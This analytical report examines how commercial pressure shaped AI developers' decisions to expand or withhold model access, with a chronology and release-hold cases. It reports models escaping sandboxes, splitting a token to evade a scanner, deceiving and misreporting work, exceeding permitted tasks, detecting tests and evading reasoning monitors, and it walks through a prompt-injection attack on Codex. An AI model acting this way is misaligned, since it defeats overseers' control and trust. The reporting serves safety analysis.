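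Altman's position looks more like a stag hunt. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law to begin. However, he had promised to admit evaluators, which a company can do without delaying anything. His willingness to go first is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a profitable model because its rivals had promised to do so.

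Companies may also have different payoffs. Suppose Larkfield has the payoffs of a stag hunt and Merrow has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Merrow releases no matter what Larkfield does, and Larkfield, knowing this, releases too. One company like Merrow is enough to make all the others unwilling to wait. Zuckerberg's remarks could mean that Meta is such a company, but they could equally mean that he thinks each developer can safely judge its own models.

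Many people cast China in Merrow's role. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applies a two-player model. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. According to the article, Amodei assumes this outcome in his essay and wants to prevent it with export controls on chips. In the model, though, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and depriving it of chips doesn't change how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a country's interest at all, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

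American antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, even when each would slow down if the others did. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement among rivals to slow development as an illegal restriction of output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Companies can announce plans separately, but each then has to guess whether the others will follow. Some critics welcome this obstacle. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

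For ordinary products, developers have behaved as if releasing were the best choice whatever their rivals did. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, soon after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace. Google may have judged them safe, and it had never promised to stop launching products. The stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to wait if the others do, is more plausible for systems that their own developers fear, because a company that releases one alone then endangers itself. Amodei says the Hugging Face attack and the accelerating use of AI to build AI changed his mind about slowing down. If his rivals now also fear harm to their own companies, they may keep a promise to wait that they would have broken in 2023.

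## From text-only models to agents on the internet

The fourth premise of the commercial argument is that developers have repeatedly widened access to their systems without an AI persuading them to. This history starts a year before ChatGPT, when OpenAI gave a language model a web browser for a research project.

### A browser that could only read

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to answer open-ended questions with a paragraph and references. At each step the model received the question and part of a web page as text and replied with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

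The model had live access to the web during training as well as in use, and the paper discusses the risks. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a respectable-looking source for its own answer. Even if nobody had shown it how, training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model stumbled on it. But this browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues wrote, citing a science-fiction novel, that a capable enough system might get around such limits. They thought theirs was far below that level and judged the risk very low.

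They also said that as models become more capable, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them access to the web, even during training. They suggested measures such as tripwire tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave and alert its developers if it does.

WebGPT is relevant to the dispute over whether safety advocates helped to end boxing by dismissing it. Nakano and colleagues considered escape and went ahead because they thought the model was too weak, not because they thought boxes were useless. They also thank two safety researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, for suggesting the project. OpenAI never sold WebGPT, so customers had little to do with the company's first step toward the open internet.

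### The steps since then

These are the main steps, with the time since the one before:

| Date | System | New access | Who opened it | Time since last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Reading the live web, for research only | OpenAI | – |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | The general public, without the web | OpenAI | 11 months |
| 7 February 2023 | Bing Chat | Current search results | Microsoft | 10 weeks |
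| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Web pages, code execution, other companies' services | OpenAI | 6 weeks |
| 30 March 2023 | Auto-GPT | Long chains of actions on a user's computer | Toran Bruce Richards, an independent developer | 1 week |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude's computer use | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Anthropic | 19 months |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | Clicking and filling in forms on websites | OpenAI | 3 months |
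| 16 May 2025 | Codex | A customer's private code, offline | OpenAI | 4 months |
| 3 June 2025 | Codex with internet access | Websites the customer allows | OpenAI and each customer | 18 days |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Browser, command line and linked accounts together | OpenAI | 6 weeks |
| Late January 2026 | OpenClaw, as it became popular | A user's email, files and online services | Peter Steinberger and each user | 6 months |

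OpenAI launched ChatGPT without WebGPT's browser. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) notes that the chatbot could draw only on its training data, which ended in 2021. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and said it wanted feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses.

Microsoft was more open about competition. At the launch of Bing Chat, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a race was starting that day. Microsoft admitted users from a waiting list, and in long conversations the chatbot became erratic. It told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five questions, but it began to relax the limit within days.

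OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) says the company introduced plugins because users had been asking for them since ChatGPT came out and because it wanted to study their real-world use and safety problems. The first plugins came from twelve outside services, including Expedia and Instacart, and OpenAI ran a browser and a code interpreter itself. Before the launch, testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore started with a small group of users and allowed the browser only to fetch pages. It excluded "transactional" operations, such as submitting forms, because they left more room for security and safety problems. It also kept the code interpreter offline, which it called "the right initial tradeoff".

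A week later Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer, published Auto-GPT. This free program repeatedly fed GPT-4's answers back to it and asked for the next step, so the model could pursue a goal by searching the web and writing files. By default the user had to approve each step. An optional continuous mode removed this requirement, though the documentation advised against using it. OpenAI sold the API access that Auto-GPT ran on but did not build the program. Once a developer sells a model's text output, customers can attach their own tools.

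In May 2023 OpenAI began extending browsing to all paying users. It withdrew the feature in July because the browser sometimes showed the full text of pages against their owners' wishes, and restored it in September.

Anthropic released computer use as a test version for developers. It said it wanted their feedback, and that it was better to face the safety problems while models were still fairly weak than to add the ability later to a much more dangerous model. It built classifiers (programs that sort text or actions into categories) to detect misuse, and advised developers to run the model on an isolated virtual machine and have a person confirm important actions.

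OpenAI first offered Operator to Americans who paid $200 a month. Users typed their own passwords, and Operator asked for confirmation before completing a purchase and refused some tasks, such as bank transfers. OpenAI kept similar confirmations in ChatGPT agent and added safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution. Altman told users he would not trust the agent with high-stakes tasks or much personal information until the company had studied it in public use.

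A single programmer created OpenClaw, which The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* calls a hobby project. It runs on the user's own hardware and, according to Morris's *OpenClaw Creator Joins OpenAI as Autonomous Agents Go Mainstream*, manages email and uses online services with limited supervision. Its safeguards depend mostly on what each user connects to it, and no single company can switch off every copy.

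By January 2025, OpenAI was selling the form-filling that it had left out of its 2023 browser for safety reasons. Nakano and colleagues had asked for more proof of safety as models improved, and developers did publish more. The plugins announcement describes its testing in a paragraph, while Operator and ChatGPT agent each came with a system card, a longer report on tests and safeguards. But it is hard to say whether the proof kept pace with the models, because OpenAI never set a level of proof for web access itself, and its safety framework has no threshold for a model that can act online.

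### How Codex went online

Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and repairing software, began with stricter containment than the agents before it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), each task ran in its own isolated cloud container, which held a copy of the customer's code. According to OpenAI's system card, the container could download the software it needed during setup, but OpenAI cut the connection before the model started work. The model could then edit files and run commands but could not reach any website.

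OpenAI was already selling Operator, which had a live browser. It treated Codex differently, probably because Codex could read a company's private code. An attacker has everything needed to steal secrets from an agent that holds them, reads text written by strangers and can send messages out.

On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let customers connect Codex to the internet during tasks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the connection was off by default and customers had to enable it for each environment. OpenAI said the connection was for installing and upgrading software packages and running tests that need outside resources, in a passage quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’*. Customers could already download packages during setup, so the change mainly helped when the agent needed something unforeseen during a task.

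OpenAI's *Agent internet access* names the risks. Codex might leak code or passwords, bring in malicious or vulnerable software, or copy material whose licence forbids it. It might also fall for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read. OpenAI gives an example:

1. A customer asks Codex to fix a problem that someone has reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
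2. The report asks the reader to run a certain command and provide the output.
3. Codex runs the command, which sends a record of the customer's latest change to the attacker's server.

The customer has two main controls besides the switch itself. One is a list of permitted websites, which can be empty, include every site, or start from a preset of about 70 sites that programmers commonly use. The other permits only requests designed to fetch data, not send it. Either the preset list or the limit on requests would stop the attack in the example, because the attacker's server is not on the list and the command sends data. But GitHub is on the list, so Codex could still read the hidden instructions. If the customer allows every website, even a fetch request can leak a secret by including it in the requested address.

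Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thought the approach looked sensible and noted that the settings screen includes a warning about the risks. A year later, the cloud version of Codex still worked offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI has not published how many customers change that setting.

Eighteen days is too short for OpenAI to have learned much from the offline version, so it had probably been preparing the option before the launch. It had not solved prompt injection either. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* still described some risks of network access as not "fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". OpenAI knew of a danger it could not remove, and it let each customer decide whether to accept it.

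### Inside the company first

A model often has tools and a network connection inside the company before any customer can use it. When OpenAI launched Codex, its engineers were already using it for daily work. Anthropic built a feature that lets Claude Code act without a person's approval, and tested it on its own staff before making it the default for customers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, although the contest's instructions are to submit work on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted its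 results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and built on it. Six later record-setting submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the contest. The damage was small, but closing the submission could not undo what other entrants had learned.

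In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two so that the scanner would not recognize it, then rejoined the pieces. It told the user, and wrote in its own reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can halt the work. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught many more of them, and OpenAI rated the misses as low severity. It then restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention since.

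In this report's terms, giving the staff the model was a voluntary release, and the post on GitHub was a technical escape. The model didn't need a manager to give it public network access to reach the internet, but somebody had to give it a computer and hours of unsupervised time. OpenAI concluded that the episode reinforced the value of "iterative deployment", its name for releasing a system gradually and learning from its use. That is a fair reading, since the tests before deployment had missed the behaviour. But OpenAI would presumably also have counted a trouble-free trial in the policy's favour, so the episode can't show that the policy is right.

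Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any given time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. The company flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them to people. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses many harmful actions, and the figures alone don't show which.

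Anthropic published these numbers voluntarily, saying that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). But most internal use is never made public, so a chronology based on launches dates many connections later than they happened.

### Users who stop checking

Developers have also left part of the decision to their customers. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action it took on their computers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people who had signed up since 19 September 2025 let the agent run without any approvals. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

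The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for some of them, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who run 750 sessions in a few months are also unusual users, and may have been less cautious from the start.

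Not all agents run this freely. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its API. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. However, Claude itself classified these actions, and it could not see everything the customers' systems did.

By August, Claude Code users were approving permission requests almost automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, although they rejected 39% of the longer plans Claude showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic replaced the prompts for most subscribers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

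Anthropic supported the change with an experiment. An outside firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

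The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, so a person checking alongside it would have cut the misses to 110. Willison pointed out that the remaining 11% still matters. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers with their own code at stake, and Anthropic was studying its own product. But even if real users are three times as attentive, they would miss more than half of such commands.

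A permission request is the closest thing in everyday software to Yudkowsky's game, since an AI asks for something and a person may refuse. In this experiment, 86% of people approved a plainly dangerous request that came with no argument. They approved it because they weren't paying attention, so an AI might not need to be persuasive to get a tired user to approve something dangerous.

### Why they opened the gate

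None of these developers has cited an AI's advice as a reason for widening access. Such advice is very unlikely to have played any part in the early steps. Its role is less clear in 2026, when AI systems were doing much of the research at the companies that made the decisions, but there is no public evidence that an AI argued for its own release. The fourth premise holds up well on that point.

The chronology alone does not show that profit was the reason. Developers usually cite usefulness, and an agent that can install a missing package is plainly more useful than one that can't. But customers pay for useful things, so we would see the same facts whether OpenAI cared about its users, its revenue or both. The large sums companies have earned from agents don't distinguish these motives either.

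A developer that releases a system to learn from real use should begin with a few users and retreat when it learns something bad. Some of the record fits this motive, since Microsoft shortened Bing's conversations, and OpenAI withdrew its browser for a time in 2023 and paused its long-running model in 2026. But a developer can learn from a good sample of users without releasing to everyone who will pay. The motive therefore explains a small trial of Codex better than it explains OpenAI's expansion of Codex to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on the day it added internet access, when it had the least experience with that feature.

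The best explanation for giving WebGPT internet access is that its developers believed it was safe. Nakano and colleagues gave reasons for that belief, and the model was weak. Anthropic's argument for computer use also depended on the model's weakness. By 2025, developers were making more modest claims about safety. OpenAI did not claim that Codex was safe from prompt injection, and Anthropic claims only that auto mode is at least as safe as what users were already doing. Anthropic's experiment also suggests that the manual approvals it had relied on since Claude Code's launch in early 2025 gave much less protection than they seemed to.

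Evidence of commercial motives is strongest where companies spoke about rivals, as Nadella did, or gave paying customers first access. OpenAI may well have expected plugins to sell, so the apparent weak demand for them does not rule out a commercial motive. In June, Willison (2023) relayed a report that Altman thought plugins had not yet found a real market, and OpenAI shut them down in 2024.

OpenClaw is a harder case for the commercial argument. Steinberger told Fortune (2026) that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on it, so he can't have kept it going for immediate profit. Companies took an interest within weeks of its becoming popular. Mark Zuckerberg contacted Steinberger personally, and on 15 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, which promised to support OpenClaw as an open-source project. Meanwhile, the buyer of the domain ai.com, which had sold for $70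 million, was advertising an easy-to-use version of OpenClaw. Willison (2026) suspected that this product did not exist yet, because people could only reserve a name.

A company that had kept its own agents away from people's email would therefore have faced competition from a man who was losing money. He and Richards could both do this because developers had already made the commercial decision to sell access to capable models. Profit seems to best explain how fast companies took an ability from a few testers to millions of customers. It explains less well who tried the ability first, since that was sometimes a safety-minded research team or a programmer working in their spare time.

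## When developers have held systems back

Developers have also refused to give customers access they would have paid for. Some of these cases are strong evidence against the argument that commercial pressure leads to release, because the developer thought its system was dangerous and held it back while rivals were close behind.

A developer can hold a system back in four ways, which preserve very different amounts of containment:

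- Delay: the developer keeps the system to itself for a time, then releases it.
- Limited release: only outsiders whom the developer has chosen may use the system.
- Release with a capability blocked: ordinary customers may use the system, but safeguards are supposed to stop it from doing certain work.
- Abandonment: the developer gives up on releasing that system.

A developer that limits a system's release, or releases it with a capability blocked, has still voluntarily released it in part. Developers can also pause training, which delays unfinished systems.

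| System | What the developer held back | Form | How long | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Weights of the largest version | Delay, in stages | 14 February to 5 November 2019: 264 days | Released in full |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | The whole model | Delay | Spring 2022 to March 2023: about a year | Released |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Copying a voice from a short recording | Limited release | From March 2024: more than a year | Similar tool for approved customers |
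| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | General access | Limited release | April to June 2026: about two months | General release of a model in the same class |
| Top models in training (OpenAI) | Some reinforcement learning | Training pause | Two weeks in summer 2026, longer for the largest run | Resumed, the largest run on 28 August |
| Riskier training environments (Anthropic) | Some reinforcement learning | Training pause | Several weeks in summer 2026 | New models released in September |
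| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | The whole model | Delay | 7 August to 3 September 2026: 27 days | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Advanced hacking skills | Capability blocked | From 3 September 2026 | Open to vetted groups only |
| Top models in training (OpenAI) | Training and internal use | Training pause | 20 September to 1 October 2026: 11 days | Resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | The whole model | Abandonment | From 28 September 2026 | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra after 50 days |
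| Anthropic's next model | Start of its main training | Training delay | More than six weeks in autumn 2026 | No release yet |

These are only the holds that developers made public. A company that quietly drops a model leaves no record, so there may have been more restraint. But announcing a hold also advertises the model. Critics of OpenAI complained in 2019 that calling a model too dangerous to publish was good publicity.

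### Three holds before 2026

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue any passage a user gave it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so in February 2019 it published only a version about a twelfth the size of the largest. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the largest in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had also found that readers rated the largest version's writing only slightly more credible than the second largest's, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

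OpenAI sold no products until 2020, so GPT-2 is weak evidence about commercial pressure. But the copy of GPT-2 made at Brown University is an example of how other people's releases can lead a developer to release a model it had withheld, even when it has no customers to lose. Once anyone could download an equivalent model, withholding the original gave much less protection.

Anthropic gave up the chance to release Claude before ChatGPT. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress by demonstrating what such models could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and met almost no competition. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

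Anthropic released Claude after a rival had shown how much money there was in chatbots, and that may have been part of the reason. But its original reason for withholding Claude had also expired. Anthropic had never claimed that Claude was dangerous to its users, and once everybody had seen ChatGPT, withholding Claude no longer kept a secret. A hold that depends on being ahead will end when a rival catches up, even if the developer isn't motivated by money.

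OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, does not fit well with the argument that commercial pressure leads to release. OpenAI previewed the system in March 2024 with a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI was worried about impersonation, especially in an election year. The startup ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since early 2023, so OpenAI was leaving a proven market to a competitor. A year after the preview, it still had not released Voice Engine widely. Its developer documentation has since described custom voices for eligible customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker's consent.

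Voice cloning was a small market compared with ChatGPT, and OpenAI was already using the same technology for ChatGPT's preset voices. OpenAI could therefore earn money from the harmless preset voices while holding back cloning, which criminals would want. Still, a rival sold an equivalent product throughout, and OpenAI did not release its own.

### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

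In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, many of which build or defend widely used software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It wanted these organizations to fix the vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

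Anthropic released one, Claude Fable 5, about two months later, on 9 June. A suspension soon interrupted access, but Anthropic went on to release Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) compares the November price of Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's. Fable 5.2 then cost 80% as much as the previous version.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, but the capability reached the market in about two months, with safeguards around it. Anthropic had intended this from the beginning. Giving defenders a head start requires only enough time to find and repair the worst flaws, so the eventual release doesn't show that Anthropic's resolve had weakened. Two months may not have been enough, however, because large organizations often take longer than that to install a repair after someone has written it.

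### Twenty-seven days for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. On the 7th it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra had built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file.

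OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. These had to deal with two dangers, a criminal who uses the model and a model that attacks something on its own initiative. OpenAI measured its progress on each by comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- When testers used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. Sol had refused 59%.
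- OpenAI set hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left the surrounding security systems open to attack. Sol went after them in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Sol's figure at 48% in what appears to be the same kind of test. Astra would be a large improvement on either figure. However, a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of when that is happening.

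On 3 September OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, posted a week later, lists the model as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. The limited release of the whole model lasted about a week and was closer to an orderly launch than to containment.

The block on hacking lasted longer. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary customers could use Astra for defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but not to create exploits. OpenAI opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to add members of a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected to refuse or interrupt some legitimate work, and said the restrictions would cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

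The best test of the commercial argument would be a system that its own developer thinks is dangerous, with rivals close behind, and Astra comes close to that. OpenAI responded to the danger, but it launched Astra less than four weeks after the first warning, and ordinary testing would have taken part of that time anyway. It also gave up relatively little revenue, because most of Astra's customers want spreadsheets, software and research, all of which OpenAI could still sell with the block in place. The people who most need an exploit are either criminals or professionals who can apply for vetted access.

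The block is also weaker than keeping the model on isolated machines. Astra's paying customers use a model that still has the dangerous skill, and OpenAI relies on safeguards to keep them from using it. On the test of trick requests, Astra itself complied 8.5% of the time, although classifiers and account monitoring should catch some of those cases. If someone found a reliable way around all these safeguards, the blocked capability would become available without anyone at OpenAI deciding to release it.

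### The pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's slowdown that summer to the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls and held back its larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August, after setting new security requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

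Anthropic stopped some work too. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November, Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by more than six weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. After one of its agents got around a network restriction on 20 September, the company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used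 them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, improved its means of shutting systems down, and resumed work on 1 October.

OpenAI resumed training under tighter restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI had previously left a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and its agents had found a weakness in almost every one. The new policy was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI called training without live internet access the responsible approach.

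The ban reverses OpenAI's earlier direction. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT live web access during training, while arguing that more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof. Five years later, OpenAI had decided that its best models did not meet that standard. The restriction has now lasted more than four times as long as the pause that led to it.

However, no customer loses anything directly when a model trains offline. Training may become slower or teach the model less about the real web, but OpenAI can still sell the resulting model, and the company gives models wider access once its staff start using them. The pauses cost money through idle computers and later launches, but OpenAI also had a strong interest in making them. Its agents had entered other companies' systems, and another break-in during the investigation could have frightened customers and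 led to lawsuits and new laws. In the decision rule, the incidents raised both p, OpenAI's estimate of the chance of a disaster, and k, the share of the damage it could expect to bear.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table whose developer announced a launch, tested the model, and then dropped it for failing on safety. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs alone and was less likely to give up on a task.

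According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user, and sometimes used outside tools when that was risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of "a trade-off", presumably between respecting limits and continuing to work when a job becomes hard.

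OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, just before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want something new to present. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes that the company gave no new date. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause then under way.

OpenAI made a sacrifice by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a limited one. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI also sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, which appears in Willison's price comparison. Customers who pay for agents to work unsupervised strongly dislike agents that exceed their instructions and then misreport what they did, so even a company with no concern for public safety might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra as a defective product. The politics were also unfavourable to a release,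 since a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue agents that week and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than they would have for an October release. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that, by OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a set of long professional tasks, at under a third of the cost per task.

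OpenAI had hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains further to make a product. GPT-6.2 may therefore be much the same system with different final training. If so, "abandonment" is too strong a word for what happened to GPT-6.1. In November OpenAI described GPT-6.1 as a model it had held back because it needed more time.

The system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agents at work. That suggests OpenAI had brought the tendency to exceed instructions back to its earlier level. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles GPT-6.1's failure to disclose accurately what it had done, though it seems milder, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 anyway. GPT-6.2 may have been far more honest than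 GPT-6.1, which would make releasing it consistent with holding GPT-6.1 back. Scores for all three models on the same tests would settle this.

### Postponement or restraint?

One reading of these cases is that, under commercial pressure, holding a system back only delays its release. GPT-2, Claude, the Mythos class and GPT-6 Astra all came out eventually, and customers waited less than two months for a replacement for GPT-6.1. Another reading is that developers do stop when a test or an incident gives them a clear enough reason. OpenAI stopped training twice, dropped a nearly finished product, and has kept its models offline during training since October.

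Both readings predict that OpenAI would release a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, but under different conditions. If developers under commercial pressure only postpone release, the successor should appear when OpenAI needs a product, with its faults reduced just enough to defend the launch. If developers show real restraint, it should appear when it passes the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, whatever OpenAI's rivals plan. The launch date fits the first prediction, while most of the alignment results fit the second. The omitted obstacles fit postponement slightly better, although a reasonable person could accept a small fault in an otherwise sound model.

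The restrictions on hacking are clearer evidence of restraint. OpenAI tightened them in November, when a company merely waiting for attention to fade would have loosened them. It planned to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals for GPT-6.2 Astra only to a smaller group with separate approval, under a programme called Daybreak Red.

The developer's decision rule can produce both kinds of behaviour. Larkfield stands to gain $200 million by releasing its enzyme system, and would bear $50 billion of the loss from a disaster. Suppose each day of waiting costs it $2 million of that gain, and its engineers know a repair that would halve the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The repair would save the company an expected $25 million, so waiting is worthwhile if the repair takes less than 12.5 days. Now suppose an incident convinces the directors that the chance was 1 in 250. Halving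 that would save an expected $100 million, and the company would wait up to 50 days.

So a company that cares only about its own money will still stop after a frightening incident, but not for long enough. In the original case, the repair prevents $500 million of expected harm to everyone. If waiting also costs Larkfield's users $3 million a day, delay costs $5 million a day in total. Waiting up to 100 days would then be worthwhile, but Larkfield's directors would give up after 12.5 days.

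The same arithmetic implies that holds should be common when engineers know what to repair and rare when they don't. If no repair is expected, waiting has no benefit, and the company has to choose between releasing the system as it is and giving up the whole $200 million. Most of the 2026 cases involved problems that developers believed they could reduce within weeks, such as a badly configured network, weak refusals or a fault in the last stage of training. None of them shows what OpenAI or Anthropic would do about a danger that might take years to solve.

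GPT-6.2's system card contains a possible example of such a danger. The model showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has no plan to fix this. If he is right, later models could fail their tests less often without being any safer, and developers who would stop for a clear reason would have one less often.

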